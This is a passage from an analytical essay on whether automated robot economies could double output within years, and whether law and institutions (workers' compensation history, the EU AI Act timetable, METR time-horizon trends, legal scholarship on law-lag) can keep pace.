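In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to measure those needs. His input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, the new equipment needed for growth, and what people consume. To find the fastest possible growth, one sets consumption to zero and looks for the highest rate at which every industry still produces enough.

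In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but the structure of the economy stayed roughly the same over those years. A machine economy would have a very different structure, so the tables would have to be reliable far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

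### Forethought's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that an industrial explosion would have three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through a phone camera and giving advice as they work. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers. No single robot would copy itself, but a network of factories could make everything in the network. The third stage is nanotechnology, for which the evidence so far is a handful of reactions in one company's laboratory.

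Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying factors of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, then rounding down. A shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

This is probably their weakest estimate. The factors overlap, since some firms are unusually productive partly because they employ the best workers. Others are productive because they have newer machines, which good advice cannot supply. Binder uses a much smaller figure in Part 3 of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. According to the statistics he cites, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average one, and he assumes AI management could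 close only about a third of the gap. Ten times the output would also need roughly ten times the steel and concrete, however well AI directed the builders.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the stock of robots would take to double, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it.

One calculation compares the output of American manufacturing with the capital used to produce it. The page gives $2.6 billion of output in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which republishes US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts manufacturers' value added that year at $2.67 trillion. The Bureau's capital figures, republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, show $2.81 trillion in nondurable manufacturing and $1.85 trillion in nine durable-goods industries. Adding electronics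 and electrical equipment could plausibly bring the total to $5.4 trillion.

The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which is about one half, as in the invented example. The page also prints the formula for the doubling time upside down, but the calculation correctly divides capital by annual output, which gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI control could make the equipment two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

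But much of what manufacturers make is food, fuel and medicine, which can't be used as parts of a factory. Manufacturers also held only about 8 per cent of the $66.3 trillion of private fixed assets that FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* records for 2022. A machine economy could do without the houses in the rest, but along with its factories it would have to double the power stations, railways and mines that they depend on.

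The other estimate is of how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The cost and time of building new factories raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human designers and managers lower it to about one year.

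Davidson and Hadshar are less definite by the end of their appendix, where they estimate that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar also call the piece a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

### Doubling in days

Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If the cost of a robot halved, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost halves, based on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew.

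Davidson and Hadshar use animals to judge how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria double faster, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

The animals show that physics allows complicated things to reproduce this quickly. But a fruit fly starts with fruit, which a plant has already made from air, water and sunlight, while a robot economy would have to start with ore.

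Davidson and Hadshar also check whether robots would fill the Earth before they could be made that quickly. They extend the cost trends from under 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. The middle trend gives a doubling time of a few hours, and the most favourable one gives less than a second. No factory can build another factory in less than a second, so a trend drawn from ordinary industries evidently can't be extended that far.

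### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applies von Neumann's method to US government tables for 2017 covering 402 industries. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. This gives some support to Forethought's estimate, though the two are not fully independent, because Binder helped suggest the first of Forethought's methods and Davidson commented on Binder's project.

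Binder's main assumption is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it. He also assumes that factories keep their 2017 methods and that invention stops once the technology needed to replace workers exists.

The tables don't show that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also do manual work, so Binder argues for this separately. Some remote jobs require real-time control and a good sense of how objects move, so a system that could do every remote job should be able to operate a robot. People have also used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the late 1940s, including handling radioactive material and performing surgery. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine is evidently physically capable of it.

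This is a good argument about jobs that people have done remotely, but surgical robots are expensive, and their success doesn't show that a $30,000 robot could lay cable or repair a furnace. The robots in the tests described earlier often failed at much easier tasks. Binder would say that those robots lack AGI, which is true, but then his first assumption hides much of the difficulty.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of his calculation, includes a case in which both robots and the computing needed to run them cost ten times his main estimate. In that case, the economy still doubles in about 1.5 years if factories run day and night.

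Robot costs matter little because robots are a small part of what the economy has to build. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. But even if labour were free, the economy would take about ten months to double, since it would still need new factories, machine tools and power stations. The table below shows how the estimated doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. Each row includes the costs and delays from the rows above it, and all rows assume that factories run day and night with pauses for maintenance.

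| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These speeds apply only to an economy already organised for growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from about 5 to 20 per cent. Today's economy is more like the example in which most of the machines make the wrong product. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, even if people reinvested everything they could,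 and that the next doubling would take roughly half as long.

Binder thinks new production methods could make growth faster. His central estimate in Part 3 is a doubling every four to eight months, using only methods that exist or have existed. Some of the gain comes from returning to older methods. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but also increases the amount of capital that has to double. If robots were cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and simple equipment might be a better design to copy. But he describes this part as a "grab bag" of effects with their own uncertainties.

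### What economists dispute

*Explosive growth* usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, comparable to the jump that came with the Industrial Revolution. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave three reasons to expect it. AI workers could multiply quickly. Automating many tasks quickly would cause a jump in output. And if the workforce could grow along with the number of machines, doubling both might more than double output, because everyone can use the same new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and did not find them decisive. Most of the later debate is about the same obstacles.

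The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, because machines could reproduce themselves. Automating only research might not be enough to raise growth that much. This supports Binder's emphasis on factories over new ideas.

Forecasts of slow growth mostly start from a different premise. Binder cites a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade, and objects that it assumes AI's abilities will stay roughly at their 2023 level. He concludes that people who predict slow growth are predicting that full automation won't happen, "a claim about technology rather than economics". But his own forecast also rests on a claim about technology. Grilo (2026) makes this objection in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, saying that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little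 about how likely it is.

The best economic argument against an explosion is that partial automation would leave "weak links" that restrain growth, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. When every task in a chain is necessary, output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly. A kitchen with one waiter, for example, won't serve meals sooner by adding ovens. Jones and Tonetti find that automation has helped key American industries mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. The tasks left to people would then hold back the rest. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and they caution that its numbers will change.

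Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned to do the last tasks too. This assumes that almost anyone can do any job. Suppose the last task employs 5 per cent of workers today, but only 10 per cent of all workers could do it in time. Production could then only double before further growth required more training or another invention.

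Jones and Tonetti also differ from Binder in what they measure, which is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. If factories made goods almost free while people still taught children and cared for the old, most spending might move to those services, and GDP might grow slowly even as steel output rose rapidly. Steel output matters more for control over the physical world. Automating care homes doesn't affect how many drones a country can build, unless a lack of automated care forces drone workers to leave their jobs to look after their parents.

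### Waiting for factories

Construction time is a more stubborn limit than labour. In the single-product example, suppose each new machine takes a year to come into use. The machines arriving now were made from last year's smaller output, so the growth rate becomes

*g* = 0.5*e*^(−*g*) − 0.05.

The solution is about 0.31, so the stock doubles in 2.2 years instead of 1.5. If machines were ten times as productive, the stock would double every seven weeks without the delay and about every six months with it. A fixed delay lengthens the doubling time by a larger factor when the economy could otherwise grow faster.

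Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. Even if buildings take an average of two years to come into use and equipment takes six months, his model still gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years. But Part 3 leaves out the long queues for products such as turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they reflect a backlog of orders rather than the time needed to build each one. That is reasonable for an economy with a balanced set of factories. During the transition, when every investor would want the same turbines at once, the queues might be the main problem.

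Recent American experience shows that investment in factories can grow much faster than manufacturing output. According to FRED's *Private fixed investment*, spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024. Over the same three years, manufacturing output grew by about 19 per cent before adjusting for inflation. Some of the new factories have yet to open, but nearly tripling the rate of construction does not mean tripling production.

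A broad industry category could also hide a shortage of one product. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his categories might conceal the problem. The reader's worry seems justified. An input-output table treats chip-making equipment as something that more spending can buy, but only a few firms can make the most advanced equipment, and some of their knowledge has never been written down.

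### Metal, power and heat

Shortages of most minerals are unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early. Mining is only about 1 per cent of American output, so even a large increase in its costs has a modest effect. Binder estimates that poorer ores might double or triple the capital needed to mine copper and similar metals during the first several doublings, but that more expensive metal would slow growth only slightly.

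Oil would run short much sooner, because building an economy four times the present size with today's methods would largely exhaust the reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's economy would double about every year and a half on nuclear power, or on solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with less than a year on fossil fuels. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

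Energy also limits how fast production can grow. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy that went into making it, an economy powered only by such panels can't double in a month. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a solar electricity industry using current technology would take about 1.6 years to make up for everything it consumes. He also sketches a system of very thin panels, built to last one year instead of 25, which could double in weeks even counting the factories that make it. Some of its components have never been produced at scale, and he is less sure whether robots and chips could keep up.

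Electricity supply is currently growing far more slowly. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes hundreds of planned American datacentres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts, often due for completion in two or three years. The think tank, which generally favours expanding energy supply, says this pace is straining supply chains, the workforce and utilities used to flat demand. Robots might solve the shortage of electricians, but only once there is enough electricity to build and run them.

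*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) makes the more sweeping objection that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth, because greater efficiency leads people to use more, so energy use and waste would keep rising. The limit would start to matter after about seven doublings of energy use, which would take it from about 18 terawatts today to about 1 per cent of the roughly 200,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth receives. If that energy came from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway.

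Growth at Binder's pace therefore couldn't continue for decades on Earth. But seven doublings would make the economy 128 times larger, so the thermodynamic limit wouldn't prevent the first few doublings, and those alone would transform the balance of power.

### Permission and demand

Regulation could stop an industrial explosion that is physically possible, but Binder thinks it would probably only slow it down. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, China might gain a much larger industrial base. However, factories are easier to find than computer programs, and governments can restrict the land, power lines and imported parts that factories need. Binder's fastest estimates also assume no delays for permits. His argument is therefore more convincing about whether somebody would eventually build such an economy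 than about how soon. He expects slow adoption by companies to add only a few years.

Somebody also has to want the output. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But ten times is only a little over three doublings, and somebody would have to pay for the goods going to people who may have lost their jobs. Ordinary consumption could therefore support rapid growth for some years, but probably not yearly doublings indefinitely.

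An arms race would not have this limit, since each rival state can always want more weapons than the others. Binder points out that an automated economy could also build weapons without workers and use them with fewer soldiers. Governments would then depend less on the taxes and cooperation of their citizens, as governments with oil revenue often do now. That dependence is a safeguard, and Amodei worried about losing it when he wrote about armies of drones.

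Binder adds that a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly would have four times its rival's production. The lead would matter much less at the beginning. If the first doubling took four years at a steady pace, a country two years ahead would have only about 1.4 times its rival's production. Its rivals and its own citizens would still have some time to respond.

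## What it means for institutions to lag behind technology

Time to respond is useful only if people can change their laws, agencies and habits before it runs out. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" and gave the classic account of why such changes tend to come late.

Ogburn distinguished *material culture*, such as houses, factories and machines, from *adaptive culture*, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things. A sawmill is material culture, and a rule limiting how many trees its owner may cut is adaptive culture. Cultural lag is the delay between a change in material culture and the matching change in adaptive culture.

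Ogburn thought material culture usually changes first because people adopt a steam engine to save effort or make money, without having to agree on anything else. Inventions also accumulate, so each generation of inventors has more to combine. A new law often needs the consent of people who gain nothing from it, and people are strongly attached to many customs. Ogburn did not think this order was inevitable. People could prepare an adjustment in advance, but only with a great deal of planning and prediction.

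### Industrial accidents

Ogburn's main example was compensation for injured workers. Under the old common law, a worker could sue an employer for negligence, which worked fairly well when people used hand tools and had few accidents. Machinery made accidents common. Meanwhile, from about 1840, British and American courts let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even their medical expenses.

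Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with almost automatic payments. Germany had such a law in 1884. No American state had a general one in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states did by the end of 1921. Ogburn took 1915 as the approximate date when American law caught up.

To date the start of the lag, he had to decide when accidents had become numerous enough to require compensation laws. Nobody had counted the accidents at the time, so he estimated the deaths from the size of the workforce. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, trade and transport in 1870, and he applied a later death rate of one per thousand to get 3,500 deaths a year. He concluded that the country had needed the laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

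Records show when this lag ended, but deciding when it began takes judgement. An estimate of 3,500 deaths cannot show by itself that a compensation law was due, and critics have objected that the idea of cultural lag hides such judgements. The comparison with Germany is firmer evidence, because Germany was also an industrial country and had adopted the same remedy about 30 years earlier, so Americans did not have to invent it.

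### Pace, ignorance and habit

The *pacing problem*, a narrower and more recent idea, is that technology changes faster than the law and oversight that govern it. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, popularised a version of it in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), arguing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Marchant points to rapid exponential growth in computing power and DNA sequencing, and argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have also taken longer to act in recent decades.

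The second half of that argument matters because a constant delay does not produce a widening gap in relative terms. Suppose a technology doubles in power every *D* years and a rule takes *L* years to make. When the rule takes effect, the technology is

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as powerful as when the work on the rule began. If *L* is four years and *D* is two, the factor is four, and it will be four again for the next rule. But if lawmaking slows to six years and the technology starts doubling every year, the factor becomes 64.

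Acting sooner may not solve the pacing problem, because lawmakers would know less about the technology they were regulating. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, homes, jobs and businesses depend on it, and changing it is expensive. A town could have restricted cars cheaply in 1905, but few people then could have foreseen suburbs where residents have to drive to buy milk.

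In his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland rejects delaying legal involvement until a technology is nearly ready for use, partly because early contact could influence the design while it is still flexible. That is a good reason for officials to learn about a technology early, though they would still have to decide what to require.

Values can also change slowly, and on a different schedule from the law, as drink-driving in Britain shows. An 1872 Act made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage or a steam engine on the highway, more than 20 years before the first cars arrived. Parliament explicitly extended the offence to motor vehicles in 1925. But the police had no good way to prove that a driver was drunk, and a doctor might resort to asking the suspect to walk along a straight line. Parliament did not set a legal alcohol limit and provide for roadside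 breath tests until 1967. Even then, many people saw nothing very wrong in driving home after several pints, and this attitude changed mainly in the following decades.

The law was therefore early, enforcement came about 70 years after the first cars, and public morals took longer still. The order may be different with AI. American attitudes may already be ahead of the law, as Amodei suggests, while in the European Union the law is ahead of the agencies. Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) quotes a legal consultant who said in October that member states were still setting up the authorities that will supervise AI products.

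### Where the time goes

Before a new rule can protect anyone, people have to notice a harm, gather evidence, agree on a response, draft it and enforce it. The delay *L* is roughly the total time these stages take, so speeding up one may not shorten it much. For example, a parliament that drafts a bill in a week saves little time if gathering the evidence takes years.

Institutions have trouble noticing new technology when it is still inside a company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so an official who judged AI by the products on sale would be looking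 at older systems.

Some evidence cannot be hurried. Diseases caused by asbestos usually appear decades after a person breathes the fibres, so even an alert agency would have had to wait for the first patients or rely on other kinds of evidence.

Agreement takes longer when many bodies, which political scientists call veto points, can block a proposal. New York, for example, passed a workers' compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down in March 1911, one day before a fire at the Triangle garment factory killed 146 people. Voters had to amend the state constitution before a new law could take effect in 1914.

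A bill can be delayed for a long time even when each body that can veto it is fairly cooperative. Suppose four bodies must approve a bill in the same session, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of doing so. The bill passes in about 24 per cent of sessions, so its supporters wait about four sessions on average. Most American state legislatures met only every two years in Ogburn's day, so the wait would be about eight years. This example is hypothetical, and real politicians influence one another, so a disaster such as the Triangle fire can change several votes at once.

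Ogburn also noticed that the people who need a change are often a small part of the public that must approve it. Workers suffered most of the accidents, while employers would have had to pay.

Writing and enforcing rules requires expertise, and industry often has more of it than government. AI companies can pay engineers far more than most governments do, and they own the models and the usage records, so an agency may depend on the companies it regulates for basic facts. Industry experts also sit on the committees that write technical standards for the EU's AI law. Their knowledge makes the standards more workable, but it also gives their employers some influence over what counts as compliance.

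A finished rule can create a further delay if it describes the technology of its day too closely. Marchant and colleagues give the example of American ozone limits. Congress tied its air cleanup requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency made this routine update, applying the old requirements unchanged would have been absurd, even without any surprising invention.

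### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act is a convenient example because its stages have exact dates. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Some of that time was useful. The proposal came 19 months before the release of ChatGPT and contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. If the EU had adopted the proposal within a year, it would have had a law sooner, but one with a large gap, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma.

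The Act's provisions were to begin applying in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
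| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. Politicians had agreed on the duties before the details and the enforcers were ready. The delay also gives developers a lasting advantage, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Each month of postponement therefore allows more systems to qualify for the exemption.

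### Measuring AI's pace

To compare this timetable with progress in AI, one needs a measure of AI ability. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR mostly uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Experts attempt many of them while METR records how long they take, and AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

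*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, since models are usually faster than people on tasks they can do. It also doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

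*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

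Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the test. When METR added and corrected tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made progress between the models look faster.

### The calculation

From the Commission's proposal to the Act's entry into force, 1,198 days passed. With a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of

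2^(1,198/207) ≈ 55.

Another two years passed before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. At one doubling every four months, the horizon doubles six times in two years, becoming 64 times as long. If the trend lasts, the extra 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply would add four more doublings, making it another 16 times as long.

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. With METR's figure of 89 days, the rise over the two years before the Commission could impose fines would be about 300-fold instead of 64-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Even so, a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would change the 64-fold rise to about 44-fold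 or 102-fold.

He found the horizons themselves much less certain, because one plausible error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size matters less for the comparison with the law, because it equals only about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The scale also has an upper limit, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 15-minute horizon in August 2024 would reach exactly 16 hours after a 64-fold rise. METR added the warning in May 2026, so the calculation for the following months depends on extending a trend that its tests could no longer measure well.

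Long tasks are expensive to test. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

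### What the calculation leaves out

A 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't mean that AI is 64 times as useful. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could do reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

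The figures are also weak evidence of how well models can control the physical world. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Task length doesn't measure danger either. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping may need no new law, because laws against fraud and negligence already cover much of what could go wrong. A chatbot can encourage a teenager's suicide in a few seconds, and working out who is responsible may require new legislation. A rule that is general enough could still apply after AI improves a thousandfold.

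The calculation therefore compares two speeds, neither of which shows whether the law is adequate. To measure how long a lag lasts, someone has to define adequate law, just as Ogburn had to decide when compensation became necessary. If adequate law only means being able to fine the providers of general-purpose models, the EU's lag ended on 2 August 2026. If it also includes duties for AI used in hiring, the lag will last until December 2027.

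The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, starts from the opposite view, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On that view, the duties were a mistake, so postponing them does not put Europe's law further behind technology. She objects that the EU used the amendment to buy time and left the duties largely unchanged.

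## Replies from law and governance research

Because people disagree about where the law ought to be, many law and governance researchers reject the idea that law and technology are in a race. Others accept the idea but doubt that law is losing. If either group is right, the premise that institutions adapt more slowly than technology is false, or at least badly stated.

### Four problems instead of one lag

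Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that talk of a race between law and technology assumes each has a measurable stage of progress. She says nobody had justified this assumption. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law. Others make new kinds of conduct possible, and she distinguishes four legal problems that may follow.

Sometimes a new activity needs a new rule. Nobody needed traffic laws before there were wheeled vehicles. In 2025, California passed the first American law specifically requiring AI companies to tell the authorities about serious safety incidents involving their most advanced models.

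In other cases a rule exists but people are *uncertain* how it applies. When a couple in Tennessee divorced, a trial judge treated their frozen embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. The state's supreme court later decided that embryos were neither persons nor property. Fertility treatment also made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman can now carry another's genetic child. Bennett Moses noticed that "author" might become ambiguous in the same way when a computer generates a work. In March 2025 a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, but it did not settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI.

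A rule can also be clear but have *the wrong scope*. A ban on vehicles in a park would apply to an imaginary silent car that bounces harmlessly off people, but might not apply to a noisy one that hovers above the grass. Many American state laws against sharing intimate photographs without consent covered only real photographs, not convincing AI-generated fakes of real people. A federal law passed in 2025 covers both.

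Finally, a rule becomes *obsolete* when the reason for it disappears. In 1927 American law gave radio stations exclusive frequencies because there was no other way to prevent interference. Techniques dating from the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency. The law in Amodei's example, which might let the US government record every public conversation, may be obsolete in the same way.

These problems have different remedies. One court decision may resolve an uncertainty, while a missing rule usually needs a legislature. Bennett Moses explains why legislators can't avoid all four problems by drafting in general terms. A law that specifies a stopping distance is better than one that requires anti-lock brakes, because any kind of brake could qualify. But it would still unfairly exclude a car that bounces harmlessly in a collision. A law ordering everyone to preserve human life would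 cover every future invention, but it would give carmakers hardly any guidance. Careful drafting can settle questions that legislators foresee, such as whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but nobody in 1800 would have thought to define "mother".

She therefore relies on agencies to update the details and on judges to read rules according to their purpose. One of her examples was the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, which deprived agencies of a quick way to settle uncertainty and shows that a legal system can become less adaptable while technology speeds up.

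People who worry about lag can accept all of this. Bennett Moses grants that the metaphor contains "an important insight", and the four kinds of problem can still pile up. If technology creates 30 legal problems a year and institutions solve 20, there will be 100 unsolved problems after a decade. This version of the lag does not depend on there being a finishing line, although nobody seems to have counted the backlog for AI. A count would also have to allow for importance, since a hundred doubts about authorship matter less than one missing rule about ordering pathogen DNA. Her classification is more useful than a single measure of lag because it helps identify which rules are missing.

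### Law from the start

Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of how science, technology and society affect one another, thinks that technology and social order, including law, shape each other from the start, a view known as *co-production*. She rejects the common view, summarised in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, that discoveries and inventions come first and norms follow. She thinks the idea of a race between technology and institutions rests on that mistaken view.

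Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, traces the law-lag story to Ogburn and gives a reason why lawyers find it convincing. Judges justify their decisions by citing statutes and precedents, so they have to present new ideas as old ones, whereas scientists win prizes and patents for being first. Law can therefore look slow even when lawyers are inventing something.

Her best example is the 1980 patent case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that courts and legislatures could not stop scientists from exploring by refusing patents, "any more than Canute could command the tides". But his court's decision to allow a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium itself changed the course of research, because it recognised a new kind of property and gave investors a reason to fund biotechnology.

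Liability law had a comparable effect on the internet. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Without that protection, a social network that publishes millions of unchecked posts would be a very risky business. The law was already in place when these networks emerged.

Rules about data and materials also matter. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court ruled that patients have no property rights in their excised cells, so researchers did not have to share the profits from them. AI developers depend on similar decisions about text. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The ruling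 gives AI companies a strong reason to change how they collect data, and the data affect what their models can do.

Still, law can be present from the start without restraining anyone. The patent ruling, Section 230 and the ruling on cells all removed obstacles for innovators. Jasanoff observes that in several biotechnology decisions American courts have favoured whoever seemed to be the innovator, often the party with more money. Her *Governing innovation* also describes how the United States often put the promotion and regulation of technology in separate agencies, and left many conflicts to the courts once products were already on sale. Someone who believes in a dangerous lag could say that the laws that restrain technology come late, even if those that promote it come early.

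Co-production is compatible with that claim but explains it differently. If restraint comes late partly because governments chose to promote first, they could choose a different order. The same essay gives the example of Y. V. Reddy, governor of the Reserve Bank of India before the 2008 financial crisis, who held Indian banks to stricter standards and kept them away from the complicated debt products that were making money elsewhere. Their short-term profits suffered, but they avoided the crisis that hit many Western banks. Indian families' preference for saving may also have helped. A central bank also already has inspectors and the power to license banks, whereas a new AI regulator may have neither staff nor clear authority.

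### Old rules for new machines

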